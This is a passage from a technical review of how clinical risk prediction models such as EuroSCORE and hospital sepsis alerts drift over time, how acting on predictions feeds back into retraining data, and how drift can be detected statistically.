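Hickey and colleagues attribute much of the miscalibration to this falling baseline risk, which the model does not account for. According to Van Calster and colleagues, Hickey's team suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate. That would explain both trends, since safer operations reduce deaths and lead surgeons to operate on riskier patients. The national figures are consistent with this explanation but cannot separate better care from other causes, such as more thorough recording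 of risk factors.

The ageing of the patients does not explain the growing overprediction, which also appears within age groups in *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of British data from 2002 to 2016. Among people aged 80 and over, average predicted risk changed little, from 14.2% to 15.0%, while mortality halved from 8.9% to 4.4%. Among those aged 70 to 79, average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. The ratio of observed to predicted mortality fell from roughly 0.64 to under 0.30 in both groups.

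The weights of the risk factors drifted as well as the overall level of risk. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let each weight change over time and compared the results with the fixed model. The weights stayed about the same for the urgency of the operation and for a rupture of the wall between the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack. Poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta became less dangerous than the fixed model assumed. Correcting only the intercept would therefore have left some patients' predicted risk too high.

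The error matters for audit as well as for individual patients, because health services use such scores to judge whether a surgical unit has more deaths than it should. With a national ratio of 0.37, a unit with twice the national death rate for its mix of patients would have a ratio of 0.74 and would still appear to perform better than expected.

EuroSCORE II came out in 2012, about 13 years after the original. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, warn that doctors may already have made wrong decisions by the time such an update appears. They contrast EuroSCORE with QRISK, which its developers update every year. They add that steady change during data collection leaves a model partly out of date when it is released, as happened with the shingles models.

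### EuroSCORE II, steady but wrong

EuroSCORE II was developed and validated with data from 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it quarter by quarter on all 103,404 heart and chest operations in the Dutch national registry from 2013 to 2019. The model overpredicted deaths in every quarter, with ratios of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. Some of that variation is chance, since an average quarter had only 103 deaths. The c-statistic averaged 0.86, higher than the 0.81 in the developers' validation.

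The model's performance did not change substantially over the seven years, despite large changes in the patients. Planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total, surgery on the aorta rose from 7% to 11%, and the share of patients with a recent heart attack rose from 19% to 23%. For patients who had only a bypass operation, observed mortality stayed at 1.0% to 1.1% and predicted mortality at 1.5% to 1.6%.

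A model can be badly calibrated without drifting. The Dutch predictions were about as wrong in 2019 as in 2013, and a single early correction might have lasted for years. A likely reason for this stability is that mortality for a given operation changed little, whereas overall mortality in England and Wales fell by a third during the earlier study.

An earlier test at one Dutch hospital seems to contradict the national result by finding that the model underestimated mortality, but this may be partly or wholly a result of using the median predicted risk instead of the average. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model in a single Dutch centre* covers 2,296 patients from 2012 and 2013 and bases its conclusion on a death rate of 2.4% and a median predicted risk of 1.6%. The death rate should be compared with the average predicted risk, which a few patients at very high risk pull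 well above the median.

*External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* covers 1,486 operations between January 2019 and February 2026 at a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II predicted about 47 deaths, but there were 117. It predicted too few deaths in every year from 2019 to 2025. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.89 in 2019, 4.33 in 2022 and 2.11 in 2025.

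The analysis found no significant trend over time, but with only 9 to 24 deaths a year, it could have missed a moderate one. It also tested for a steady rise or fall, which is poorly suited to a ratio that rises until 2022 and then falls. Still, the gap between this hospital and the Netherlands is far larger than any change within either, so for EuroSCORE II, the place of surgery seems to matter more than the year.

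### Three conditions in two German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed six models, one each for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals. At one, a community hospital, the models were trained on patients admitted from 2009 to 2017 and tested on patients from 2018 to 2021. At the other, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, they were trained on data from 2017 and 2018 and tested on data from 2019 to 2021. All six are transformers, a type of neural network, and use laboratory results, vital signs, medication and clinical notes.

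None of the six showed a significant change in AUROC from year to year, even during the pandemic. The yearly values were all high, between 0.89 and 0.99, partly because the team scored each patient at the end of the hospital stay, when the record already contained plenty of evidence about what had happened.

The number of alerts was less stable. At the community hospital, alerts rose for all three conditions, and most clearly for sepsis.

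| Sepsis model, community hospital | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients the model flagged | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Flagged patients for each patient with sepsis | 7.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

At the community hospital, sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged 45% more patients. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think this is probably because patients' records came to contain more observations, which gives the model more chances to detect warning signs. This may be right, although records also grew longer at the heart centre, where the share of patients flagged for sepsis stayed just under 13%. The rise at the community hospital began before the pandemic, so Covid-19 cannot be the whole cause either.

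Calibration also varied by condition. The kidney injury models stayed well calibrated at both hospitals. At the community hospital, the sepsis and delirium models drifted from the observed frequencies at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis model at the heart centre drifted slightly. To test whether the kidney models were stable only because kidney injury is common, the team reran the analysis with fewer patients and then with a lower incidence. Neither change produced a calibration shift.

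The team's preferred explanation is how the hospitals define the outcomes. The study identified kidney injury by applying a fixed rule to laboratory values, but it identified sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that staff enter at discharge, and coding habits change. It is a good hypothesis, but the team say they did not test it.

They also calculated net benefit and found no significant difference between years. This is compatible with the rise in alerts because net benefit gives false alarms very little weight when the threshold is low. The sepsis threshold at the community hospital was 2.67%, so by the t / (1 − t) rule each false alarm offsets 0.027 of a correctly flagged patient. The false-positive rate for sepsis rose by about five percentage points, or 49 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients. Together, these reduce net benefit by as much as missing 1.3 of the roughly 17 patients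 with sepsis. A nurse who has to respond to the alerts might weigh false alarms differently. The team also adjusted the incidence to be equal in every year before comparing net benefit, which removes one way a model's usefulness can change.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

The German alerts increased gradually over several years, but a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital became unusable within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. The alert used a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software. The hospital's AI committee turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* is a first-hand account, since one of its authors chairs that committee.

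The letter attributes the failure to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which would be a covariate shift, but it then says that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift. As an invented example of concept shift, suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients have a fever and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 then brings in another 200 patients with a fever, of whom 4 have bacterial sepsis. The risk of bacterial sepsis among patients with a fever falls from 20% to 8%, and a model that flags patients because they have a fever now flags three times as many people and finds four more cases.

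The explanation is plausible, but the letter does not report alert counts, accuracy before or after, or a breakdown of the patients involved. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite reports of a sepsis model whose alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. Such an increase does not prove that a model has become less accurate, because the share of patients with sepsis could also have risen. Researchers would have to compare alerts with confirmed diagnoses to show that accuracy had fallen.

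By contrast, the German heart centre's sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic than before it, and its false alarm rate did not rise. The two places differed in their models, their patients and probably the severity of their first wave, so it is impossible to say which of these explains the different results.

### Which models stay accurate

The table puts the follow-up studies side by side.

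| Model and setting | Years of later data | Calibration over time |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, US veterans, regression | 9 | Growing overprediction |
| Kidney injury, US veterans, random forest and neural network | 9 | Small, stable overprediction |
| Death within 30 days, US veterans, neural network | 7 | Stable |
| Death within 30 days, US veterans, six other methods | 7 | Worse, by varying amounts |
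| Logistic EuroSCORE, England and Wales | 10 | Ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.37 |
| EuroSCORE II, Netherlands | 7 | Steady overprediction |
| EuroSCORE II, one Latin American hospital | 7 | Large underprediction, no clear trend |
| Kidney injury, two German hospitals | 3 to 4 | Stable |
| Sepsis and delirium, German community hospital | 4 | Some shift at high predicted risks |

Discrimination was stable where these studies tracked it over time. This is a little surprising for EuroSCORE, because a change in the mix of patients should alter a prognostic model's discrimination. Perhaps risk varied about as much among the later patients as among the earlier ones. Discrimination can be less stable for a new disease, as with the Seek-COVER models, which lost about 0.07 in three years.

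Calibration depends more on how the outcome changes. The largest drift occurred where mortality fell quickly and the model had no input that reflected the improvement. The steadiest results came from the Netherlands, where mortality within each type of operation barely changed, and from Germany, where the predicted outcome, kidney injury, has a fixed laboratory definition.

The evidence on model type is mixed. The veterans' studies favour neural networks and random forests over ordinary regression, but a hospital readmission study described in *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of forecasting methods, favours logistic regression. On later data, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees (which add many small decision trees together) had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were somewhat too extreme.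 The review's commentary is less reliable than its figures. It attributes a random forest's slope of 1.41 in another study to overfitting, which normally pushes the slope below 1.

These findings may differ because flexible methods perform better under a changing mix of patients if they have a great deal of data, as the veterans' hospitals did, and otherwise pick up patterns that do not last. This is a guess that nobody has tested across these datasets. In the shingles survey, the flexible model overpredicted non-vaccination just as logistic regression did.

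Length of follow-up also affects which models look stable. The incidence of kidney injury among the veterans fell by about 2.4% a year, which would change the observed-to-expected ratio by about 9% over four years. The German community hospital had roughly 200 patients with sepsis a year, so chance alone could move its yearly ratio by 13% in either direction. A drift as slow as the veterans' would have been very hard to detect there.

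### What following a fixed model can miss

The way medical records capture illness changes over time, though these studies treat it as fixed. At the German hospitals, recorded delirium became more common while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise it. A model fitted to the earlier years would have seemed to underpredict delirium, even if patients' real risk had not changed. The researchers dropped the heart centre's data from before 2017 for this reason. This was sensible, but it also removed a period in which a deployed model would have performed poorly.

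Predictors can change in the same way. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study in which changes to how staff measured predictors caused miscalibration in nine real examples. In the Dutch registry, 36% of patients were missing the outcome or at least one value that EuroSCORE II needs, and more data were missing in the first two years than later. One cause was that doctors often recorded no grade on the scale for breathlessness in heart failure when a patient was not breathless, although the model requires at least the lowest grade. Van Dijk and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates.

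Doctors may also record a model's predictors more carefully once the model is in use, as Van Calster and colleagues note. If British surgeons began recording every risk factor because auditors would compare their results with EuroSCORE, predicted risk would have risen even if patients were no sicker. The average score did rise, but it is unknown how much of the rise came from better recording.

The treatment of high-risk patients is harder to account for. T-MACS is a model that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart attacks. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, the plan for updating it, warns that using the model changes both the mix of patients and the link between predictors and outcomes. The same could apply to EuroSCORE. A high score may prompt extra care that prevents a death. It may also lead a surgeon to turn away the frailest high-scoring patients.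 The surgical data would then exclude them, and the high-scoring patients who do have surgery would survive more often than the model predicts.

Feedback could not have affected the veterans' models, because researchers built them from old records years after the patients had gone home, when no doctor could act on the predictions. The German study also scored past records, so both are good tests of drift from outside causes but cannot measure the effects of feedback. EuroSCORE was subject to feedback, but it had no comparison group of patients whose surgeons did not know the score, so its drift combines the effects of feedback and outside causes.

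Selective publication also distorts the evidence, probably in both directions. A model that fails dramatically makes a more interesting paper than one that performs steadily for a decade. But people with a stake in a model may prefer to publish favorable results, and most of the team behind the reassuring German results work for Dedalus HealthCare, which develops such models. Van Calster and colleagues worry that journals encourage selective reporting when they require every new model to be tested on outside data, because developers can choose a setting where the model does well.

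Many studies also leave out calibration, the measure most likely to reveal drift. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes an intensive-care model that kept its AUROC above 0.80 on later patients, and cites an earlier review that found calibration was seldom reported for most kidney injury models. A model can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. EuroSCORE's AUROC was about 0.80 or better in the years when it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

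## Simulations and theory of models that change the outcomes they predict

The surgical records show drift, but not how much of it came from people acting on the predictions. Researchers have studied this feedback mainly through argument, mathematics and simulation, where they can include or remove a model's influence.

### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) set out the basic argument in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. A hospital introduces a prognostic model so that staff will act on its predictions. If their actions work, many patients with high-risk characteristics avoid the outcome, so the link between the predictors and the outcome weakens in the hospital's records. The model therefore appears to degrade faster when the model and the treatment are more effective.

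As in the vaccination example, the model may still correctly predict the risk patients would face without treatment. Lenert and colleagues doubt that refitting is always the best response, and they recommend including the interventions in the model and monitoring it closely after release.

The argument holds only if staff act on the predictions and their actions prevent the outcome. If doctors ignore the alerts, there is no feedback. If acting on a prediction makes the outcome more likely, the model looks better than it should. Worsening calibration doesn't prove that the model has helped prevent the outcome, since a new coding system can also worsen calibration.

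Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agreed about the problem but thought the proposed solution was insufficient. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, a letter to the same journal, they argue that developers have to decide which "what if" question a prediction answers. A prediction used to decide on treatment should estimate the patient's risk without that treatment. An ordinary model's predictions include the effects of past treatment, and updating a successful model adds more of these effects, which is the retraining trap.

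### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study the same problem in a more general form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for a model's weights, Z for one person's predictors and outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on that person. The standard theory of model fitting assumes that Z comes from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from using model θ. The model's average error in use, which they call its performative risk, is

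PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z drawn from D(θ)

They then define two properties.

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. Refitting it on those data returns the same model.

Retraining means choosing the next model, θₜ₊₁, to minimise the average error over data drawn from D(θₜ), the distribution that the current model produced. If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a stable model, which is not necessarily optimal.

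Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that carries a mark, X, of either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, while the actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the mark's own effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Minimising squared error gives a stable θ of μ / (1 − ε) and an optimal θ of μ / (1 − 2ε). The table shows coins marked +1, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

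| | First model, fitted before any predictions | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Predicted chance of heads | 70% | 77% | 90% |
| Actual chance once the model is in use | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| Average squared error | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.170 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 75%, then 76.3%, then 76.6%, and it settles just below 77%. The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but they make the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Neither stability nor optimality depends on whether heads is a good result. If heads represented a death, the optimal model would achieve its low error partly by making some people more likely to die.

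Retraining settles on a stable model if the distribution responds weakly enough to the model. In the general theory, the condition is ε < γ / β. Here ε limits how far the distribution can move for a given change in the model's weights, γ measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the best model, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes with the weights and the data. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If the distribution responds weakly and the error function is well behaved, every stable model is also close to an optimal one.

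With stronger feedback, a stable model can be very bad. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), where ε is between half of γ / β and γ / β, retraining still converges, but to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes later variants of retraining. One slows the process by penalising large changes between successive models. Another protects small groups, because plain retraining may favour models that suit the less variable part of the data.

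The theory assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, which rules out accumulating effects and drift from other causes. The theory therefore fits annual influenza vaccination better than shingles vaccination, but even for influenza, the assumption holds only if strains and infection levels stay the same from year to year.

### When each update reverses the last

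In the coin example, the prediction pushes the outcome towards the predicted value, so retraining moves the predictions steadily in one direction. Medical staff usually have the opposite effect, because they act to prevent what the model predicts. Liley and colleagues, who gave the earlier influenza example, show that refitted predictions overshoot in this case.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% chance of returning to hospital, and nurses' home visits lower that chance by half the model's predicted risk, in percentage points. The first model predicts 40%, and the visits it prompts reduce the real risk to 20%. A model refitted to that year's data predicts 20%, so there are fewer visits and the risk rises to 30%. With further yearly refits, the predictions are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they eventually settle at 26.7%.

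Suppose instead that nurses visit everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and that a visit cuts the risk to 10%. The predictions now alternate between 40% and 10% forever. Each model fits the previous year perfectly but is wrong about the year in which the hospital uses it. Liley and colleagues prove that predictions keep alternating between two values if, at the level where predicted and real risk would be equal, the real risk falls by at least one percentage point for each extra point of predicted risk. The exception is when the first prediction is exactly at that level.

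One illustration uses a logistic model in which staff lower a modifiable risk factor for people with a predicted risk above 50% and let it rise for everyone else, as if reallocating a fixed budget. Whether the predictions settle depends on a person's starting characteristics, so under the same updating policy they can settle for some patients and oscillate for others.

Predictions can converge without the resulting interventions preventing as many bad outcomes as the budget allows, as a counterexample from Liley and colleagues shows. They also prove that measured performance can fall from one update to the next even while the fitting method improves, because the data for each model already include the effects of its predecessor. A hospital might therefore reject an update made with a better method than its current model.

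One proposed method of updating keeps the old model in use. Staff act on the original score first, then on a second score for the risk that remains. A vaccination service would repeat last year's programme and use the new model only to decide what to add. In simple cases this moves everyone towards the same level of risk, but the cost has no upper limit, and under some patterns of intervention the predictions become chaotic. This part of the work was not peer reviewed.

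All these results depend on someone acting on the score. Liley and colleagues consider ordinary refitting appropriate when doctors use a score only to tell patients what to expect.

### Simulations with hospital records

*Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare*, by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), is an early simulation of how a model's use can change the data that later train it. One danger is that the model's mistakes become labels. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis and a model wrongly flags 90 of the others. If doctors trust the alert and record sepsis in a third of those 90, the next training set has 130 cases, and the new model will raise the alarm more readily. This feedback inflates the number of recorded cases, whereas successful treatment reduces it.

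Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) ran a larger set of simulations in the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, published in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. They object that earlier work on feedback assumed unrealistic neglect by doctors and rigid obedience to wrong predictions, so they examined what happens when a model is right and doctors use it moderately.

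The simulation used the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital and five hospitals in New York, and changed some outcomes to imitate the use of a model. It turned a chosen share of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, from zero to 75%, into survivals. The predictors did not change, so the new records included patients who looked likely to die but survived.

In the first simulation, the team divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, used a model to predict deaths in each period and retrained it for the next. They reset the threshold each time so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74, compared with a model that had no influence on outcomes. The share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%. Performance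 levelled off after two or three rounds. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the vaccination example.

These losses are surprisingly large for so little intervention, and successful treatment may not be the main cause. The simulation also included neglect, which turned 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly cleared into deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. At the baseline accuracy, the model flags 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. It also clears 396 survivors, of whom about four die from neglect. The number of deaths barely changes, but about 4% of them are now patients whom the model had cleared. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the hospital has to lower the threshold, which flags many more survivors.

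The averages over all rounds fit this explanation. The share of survivors correctly cleared fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and only seven points further, to 41%, when 50% did. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does damage even without neglect, but their headline figures all include neglect.

The second simulation tested whether using one model can degrade the training data for another. In it, the New York hospitals first used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the team then developed a model that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney injury warnings worked, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The death model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and the share of survivors it correctly identified fell from 63% to 54%.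 It also tended to overestimate risk, which is unexpected for a model trained on fewer deaths, and the preprint does not explain why.

In the third simulation, the hospitals used both models at once, and a prediction counted as invalid if staff had already changed the patient's care because of another prediction. The models made 23,053 predictions. If staff acted on 10% of them, 118 predictions of kidney injury and 141 of death became invalid. If staff acted on 75%, 5,841 and 6,962 became invalid. Vaid and colleagues call this growth exponential, although the results at these two rates fit growth with the square of the rate about as well. The simulation also assumes that these changes in care make later predictions invalid, but a change in a patient's antibiotics might leave a prediction of kidney failure as good as it was. The practical advice to issue fresh predictions after any change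 in care is still sensible.

### Tests on real records

Two recent studies of emergency departments found that retraining helped. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model fitted to records from 2016 and 2017 on the following six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838.

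These results do not contradict the simulations of feedback, because both studies ran their models on past records, where the predictions could not have influenced anyone's care. The studies show that retraining can work when the drift is caused by something other than the model. The same models might behave differently in use, because doctors decide whom to admit, and a doctor who sees a predicted 90% chance of admission may be more inclined to admit the child.

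To test feedback, a hospital would have to record who saw each prediction and what they did about it, then compare models retrained with and without the affected patients. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with a model in routine use, so the evidence that feedback damages retrained models still comes from theory, altered records and isolated cases such as the asthma rule.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

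*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can appear to perform well, the reverse of Lenert and colleagues' concern that a useful model can appear to perform poorly.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients receive a cancer treatment. In the group with fast-growing tumours, 60 die within a year, but 90 would have died without treatment. In the group with slow-growing tumours, 30 die, but 40 would have died without it. A model fitted to these records correctly predicts one-year risks of death of 60% and 30%. Doctors see the 60% risk, conclude that treatment is futile for fast-growing tumours, and stop offering it to those patients.

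| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Deaths, slow-growing tumours | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The model now ranks patients much better, but 30 more people have died. In the vaccination campaign, the AUROC fell while 360 people avoided severe disease. A hospital that judged the two models by their AUROC after release would keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

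The observed-to-expected ratio does change in the cancer example, but refitting would bring it back to 1. The new model would predict a 90% risk for fast-growing tumours, and treatment would seem pointless from the records.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration that runs against common practice. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has not changed outcomes. This is because if the model was right about every kind of patient before it was used, any change in their outcomes makes it wrong afterwards. The proof needs calibration within each kind of patient, because a benefit to one group and a harm to another can cancel out in an overall average. It also assumes that nothing else changes. In practice, outside drift could cancel the model's effect, leaving the model well calibrated even though using it had a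 real effect.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar problem with a scarce treatment. In its hypothetical example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who previously had a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. The hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%, so the patient dies without it. Retraining the model on such deaths further lowers the predicted survival of later transplant patients.

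Refusing a scarce ECMO machine to a transplant patient with a 9% chance of survival may be defensible. But once no transplant patients receive ECMO, the hospital can't learn from its own records whether their chances on it have improved.

### Recording what people did

The simplest remedy is to record whether staff acted on a prediction, and either use that record as a predictor when retraining or leave out the affected patients. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, neither approach fully restored performance. Both helped somewhat when retraining the same model, but the share of false alarms stayed high. For the second model, developed after the kidney injury model had been in use, neither approach made a noticeable difference at high rates of intervention.

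Vaid and colleagues report that models relied too heavily on the extra predictor and then did worse on new patients. The simulation's design may partly explain this. If the record marks only patients whom a warning saved, every marked patient survived, so the mark perfectly predicts survival. A real hospital would also record actions that failed or were unnecessary. Even then, the model makes its prediction for a new patient before anyone has acted on it, so it has to estimate what happens without action. That estimate depends on what kind of patients staff did not act on.

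Leaving out treated patients has the same weakness as fitting a model only to unvaccinated people. If doctors treat the flagged patients who look worst, a model fitted to the remaining patients will underestimate the risk that flagged patients face without treatment.

A record of which patients the predictions affected is still worth keeping, because every other correction depends on it. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports Vaid's advice that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. Without this tracking, a hospital might have to leave every patient the model ever flagged out of the training data.

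### Estimating risk under a stated treatment policy

In the causal approach, researchers specify a policy, such as "no statin for the next ten years" or "ECMO for anyone who meets the usual criteria", and estimate each person's risk under it. Doctors can then compare the same patient's risk under two policies. In the cancer example, they would have seen that treatment lowers the risk of death by 30 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumours and by 10 for those with slow-growing ones, so they would have had no reason to withhold treatment from the first group.

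But the original records could not have supplied those figures, because every patient in them got the treatment. They fail the positivity requirement, which calls for some patients of each kind under each policy. After the doctors changed their practice, the hospital could compare patients with fast-growing tumours across the two periods, provided nothing else had changed.

The analyst also has to account for why some patients got treatment and others did not, which is particularly hard when treatment changes over time. Suppose a doctor checks a patient's blood pressure every six months and adds a drug when it is high. The reading affects the treatment, and earlier treatment affects the reading. Including the later readings in a regression underestimates the drug's benefit, because the drug works by lowering blood pressure. But if the analyst leaves them out, the regression doesn't adjust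 for the reason the drug was prescribed and may make it look harmful. Sperrin and colleagues warn that standard regression is inadequate for this problem, known as time-dependent confounding.

They had previously used marginal structural models to estimate untreated risk when patients start treatment after the prediction. These models use the kind of weighting that Wolk and colleagues applied to unvaccinated patients, but repeat it visit by visit as treatment changes. In both cases, the weights can't adjust for anything the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked.

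Liley and colleagues suggest also using data from before the model's release, but feedback is hard to tell apart from outside drift, since both make the old records differ from the new. In their view, naive updating goes wrong because it treats the effects of intervention as drift. They also propose keeping the score unchanged and changing the response to it, for example by adjusting who gets a nurse's visit at each level of predicted risk. This works only if the score's meaning stays much the same and the service can control what staff do.

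### Leaving some people out

Holding out a random group replaces much of this modelling with an experiment. Each year the service picks some people at random and does not calculate their scores, so they get the care they would have had without the model. Liley and colleagues point out that a model fitted to this group is not influenced by the old score, and that comparing the group with everyone else amounts to a clinical trial of the model. People in the held-out group lose any benefit the model brings.

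How much they lose depends on what the service withholds. Suppose that, in the vaccination example, it withheld the vaccine from 500 of the 10,000 high-risk people. With the assumed 90% coverage and 80% effectiveness, this would cause about 18 additional cases of severe disease. The service would get only a rough estimate of unvaccinated risk from so few people. An ethics committee could hardly accept withholding a vaccine that public health authorities already recommend, since a trial may withhold a treatment only if there is real doubt about its value. If the vaccine reduces transmission, the people left out may also infect others, who had no say in the decision.

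Withholding only the extra contact that the model prompts is much easier to defend, because everyone can still get vaccinated in the ordinary way and there may be real doubt about whether the model's guidance helps. Suppose the vaccine is 50% effective and 500 people, each with a 5% risk, are not contacted. If the contact is a letter that raises coverage by two percentage points, leaving them out would lead to about 0.25 extra cases. If it is a phone call that raises coverage by 17 points, as Kaiser Permanente Washington's calls may have done, leaving them out would lead to about two.

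This kind of group shows people's risk under ordinary care, including ordinary vaccination, so it can be used to measure the effect of the outreach and to keep that effect out of the next model. It does not show their risk without the vaccine, since most of the group may be vaccinated anyway.

The more effective outreach is, the more useful a held-out group becomes, and the more its members lose by being left out. When outreach has a large effect, a model retrained without a held-out group may be badly wrong. When the effect is small, there is little feedback to correct. A service could reduce the burden on the group by keeping it small, choosing new people each year and ending the comparison early if the benefit is clear, though getting a usable result takes longer with a small group.

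During a vaccine shortage, there may be enough doses for only half of the people at a given level of risk. Choosing who gets them by lottery then causes no more expected illness than any other method. Until supply meets demand, the people still waiting provide a fair estimate of the risk of illness without vaccination.

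## How well drift can be detected

Every remedy so far depends on someone noticing that a model has drifted. A health service can monitor the model's inputs or its performance. Input monitors compare the predictors of recent patients with those of earlier patients, and a variant tracks the model's predictions. Neither needs outcomes. Performance monitors compare predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines both by a threshold. An input monitor raises an alarm when the distance between two distributions exceeds a chosen limit, and a performance monitor does so when a measure such as the AUROC falls too far below its value at validation.

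Monitoring a model's inputs can give a result within days, while monitoring its performance takes a year if the model predicts one-year risk. But only performance monitoring measures whether the predictions are wrong.

### Comparing recent patients with earlier ones

One of the simplest input monitors is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which handles one predictor at a time. Suppose the predictor is age, and the service has the ages of n earlier patients and m recent ones. For each age x, it calculates the share of each group aged x or younger, F₁(x) and F₂(x). It then finds the largest gap between the two shares and reports a shift if

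max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

The constant 1.36 means that about 5% of comparisons will exceed the limit even when nothing has changed. With 1,000 patients in each group, the limit is 0.061. If 40% of the earlier patients and 47% of the recent ones are under 60, the gap is at least 0.07 and the test flags a shift.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one predictor and one comparison. If a service tests 48 unrelated predictors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%. Dividing the 5% among the 48 tests brings that chance down to about 5% but raises the limit to 0.087, so the monitor misses smaller shifts. Repeated testing also increases false alarms. One test a month at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

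Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 100,000 patients in each group, the limit is 0.006, so the test will detect changes of less than one percentage point that may not matter to any patient.

Testing predictors separately can also miss a change in how they combine, such as heart failure becoming more common in younger patients and less common in older ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the predictors together. The analyst chooses a function k that scores how similar two patients are, and calculates

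MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, patients are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling patients between the groups many times shows how large the result can get by chance, which gives the limit. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists MMD as effective for data with many predictors, but MMD depends on a suitable choice of k. Dolin, Li and colleagues also warn that tests need more patients as the number of predictors grows.

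### Adding up the errors

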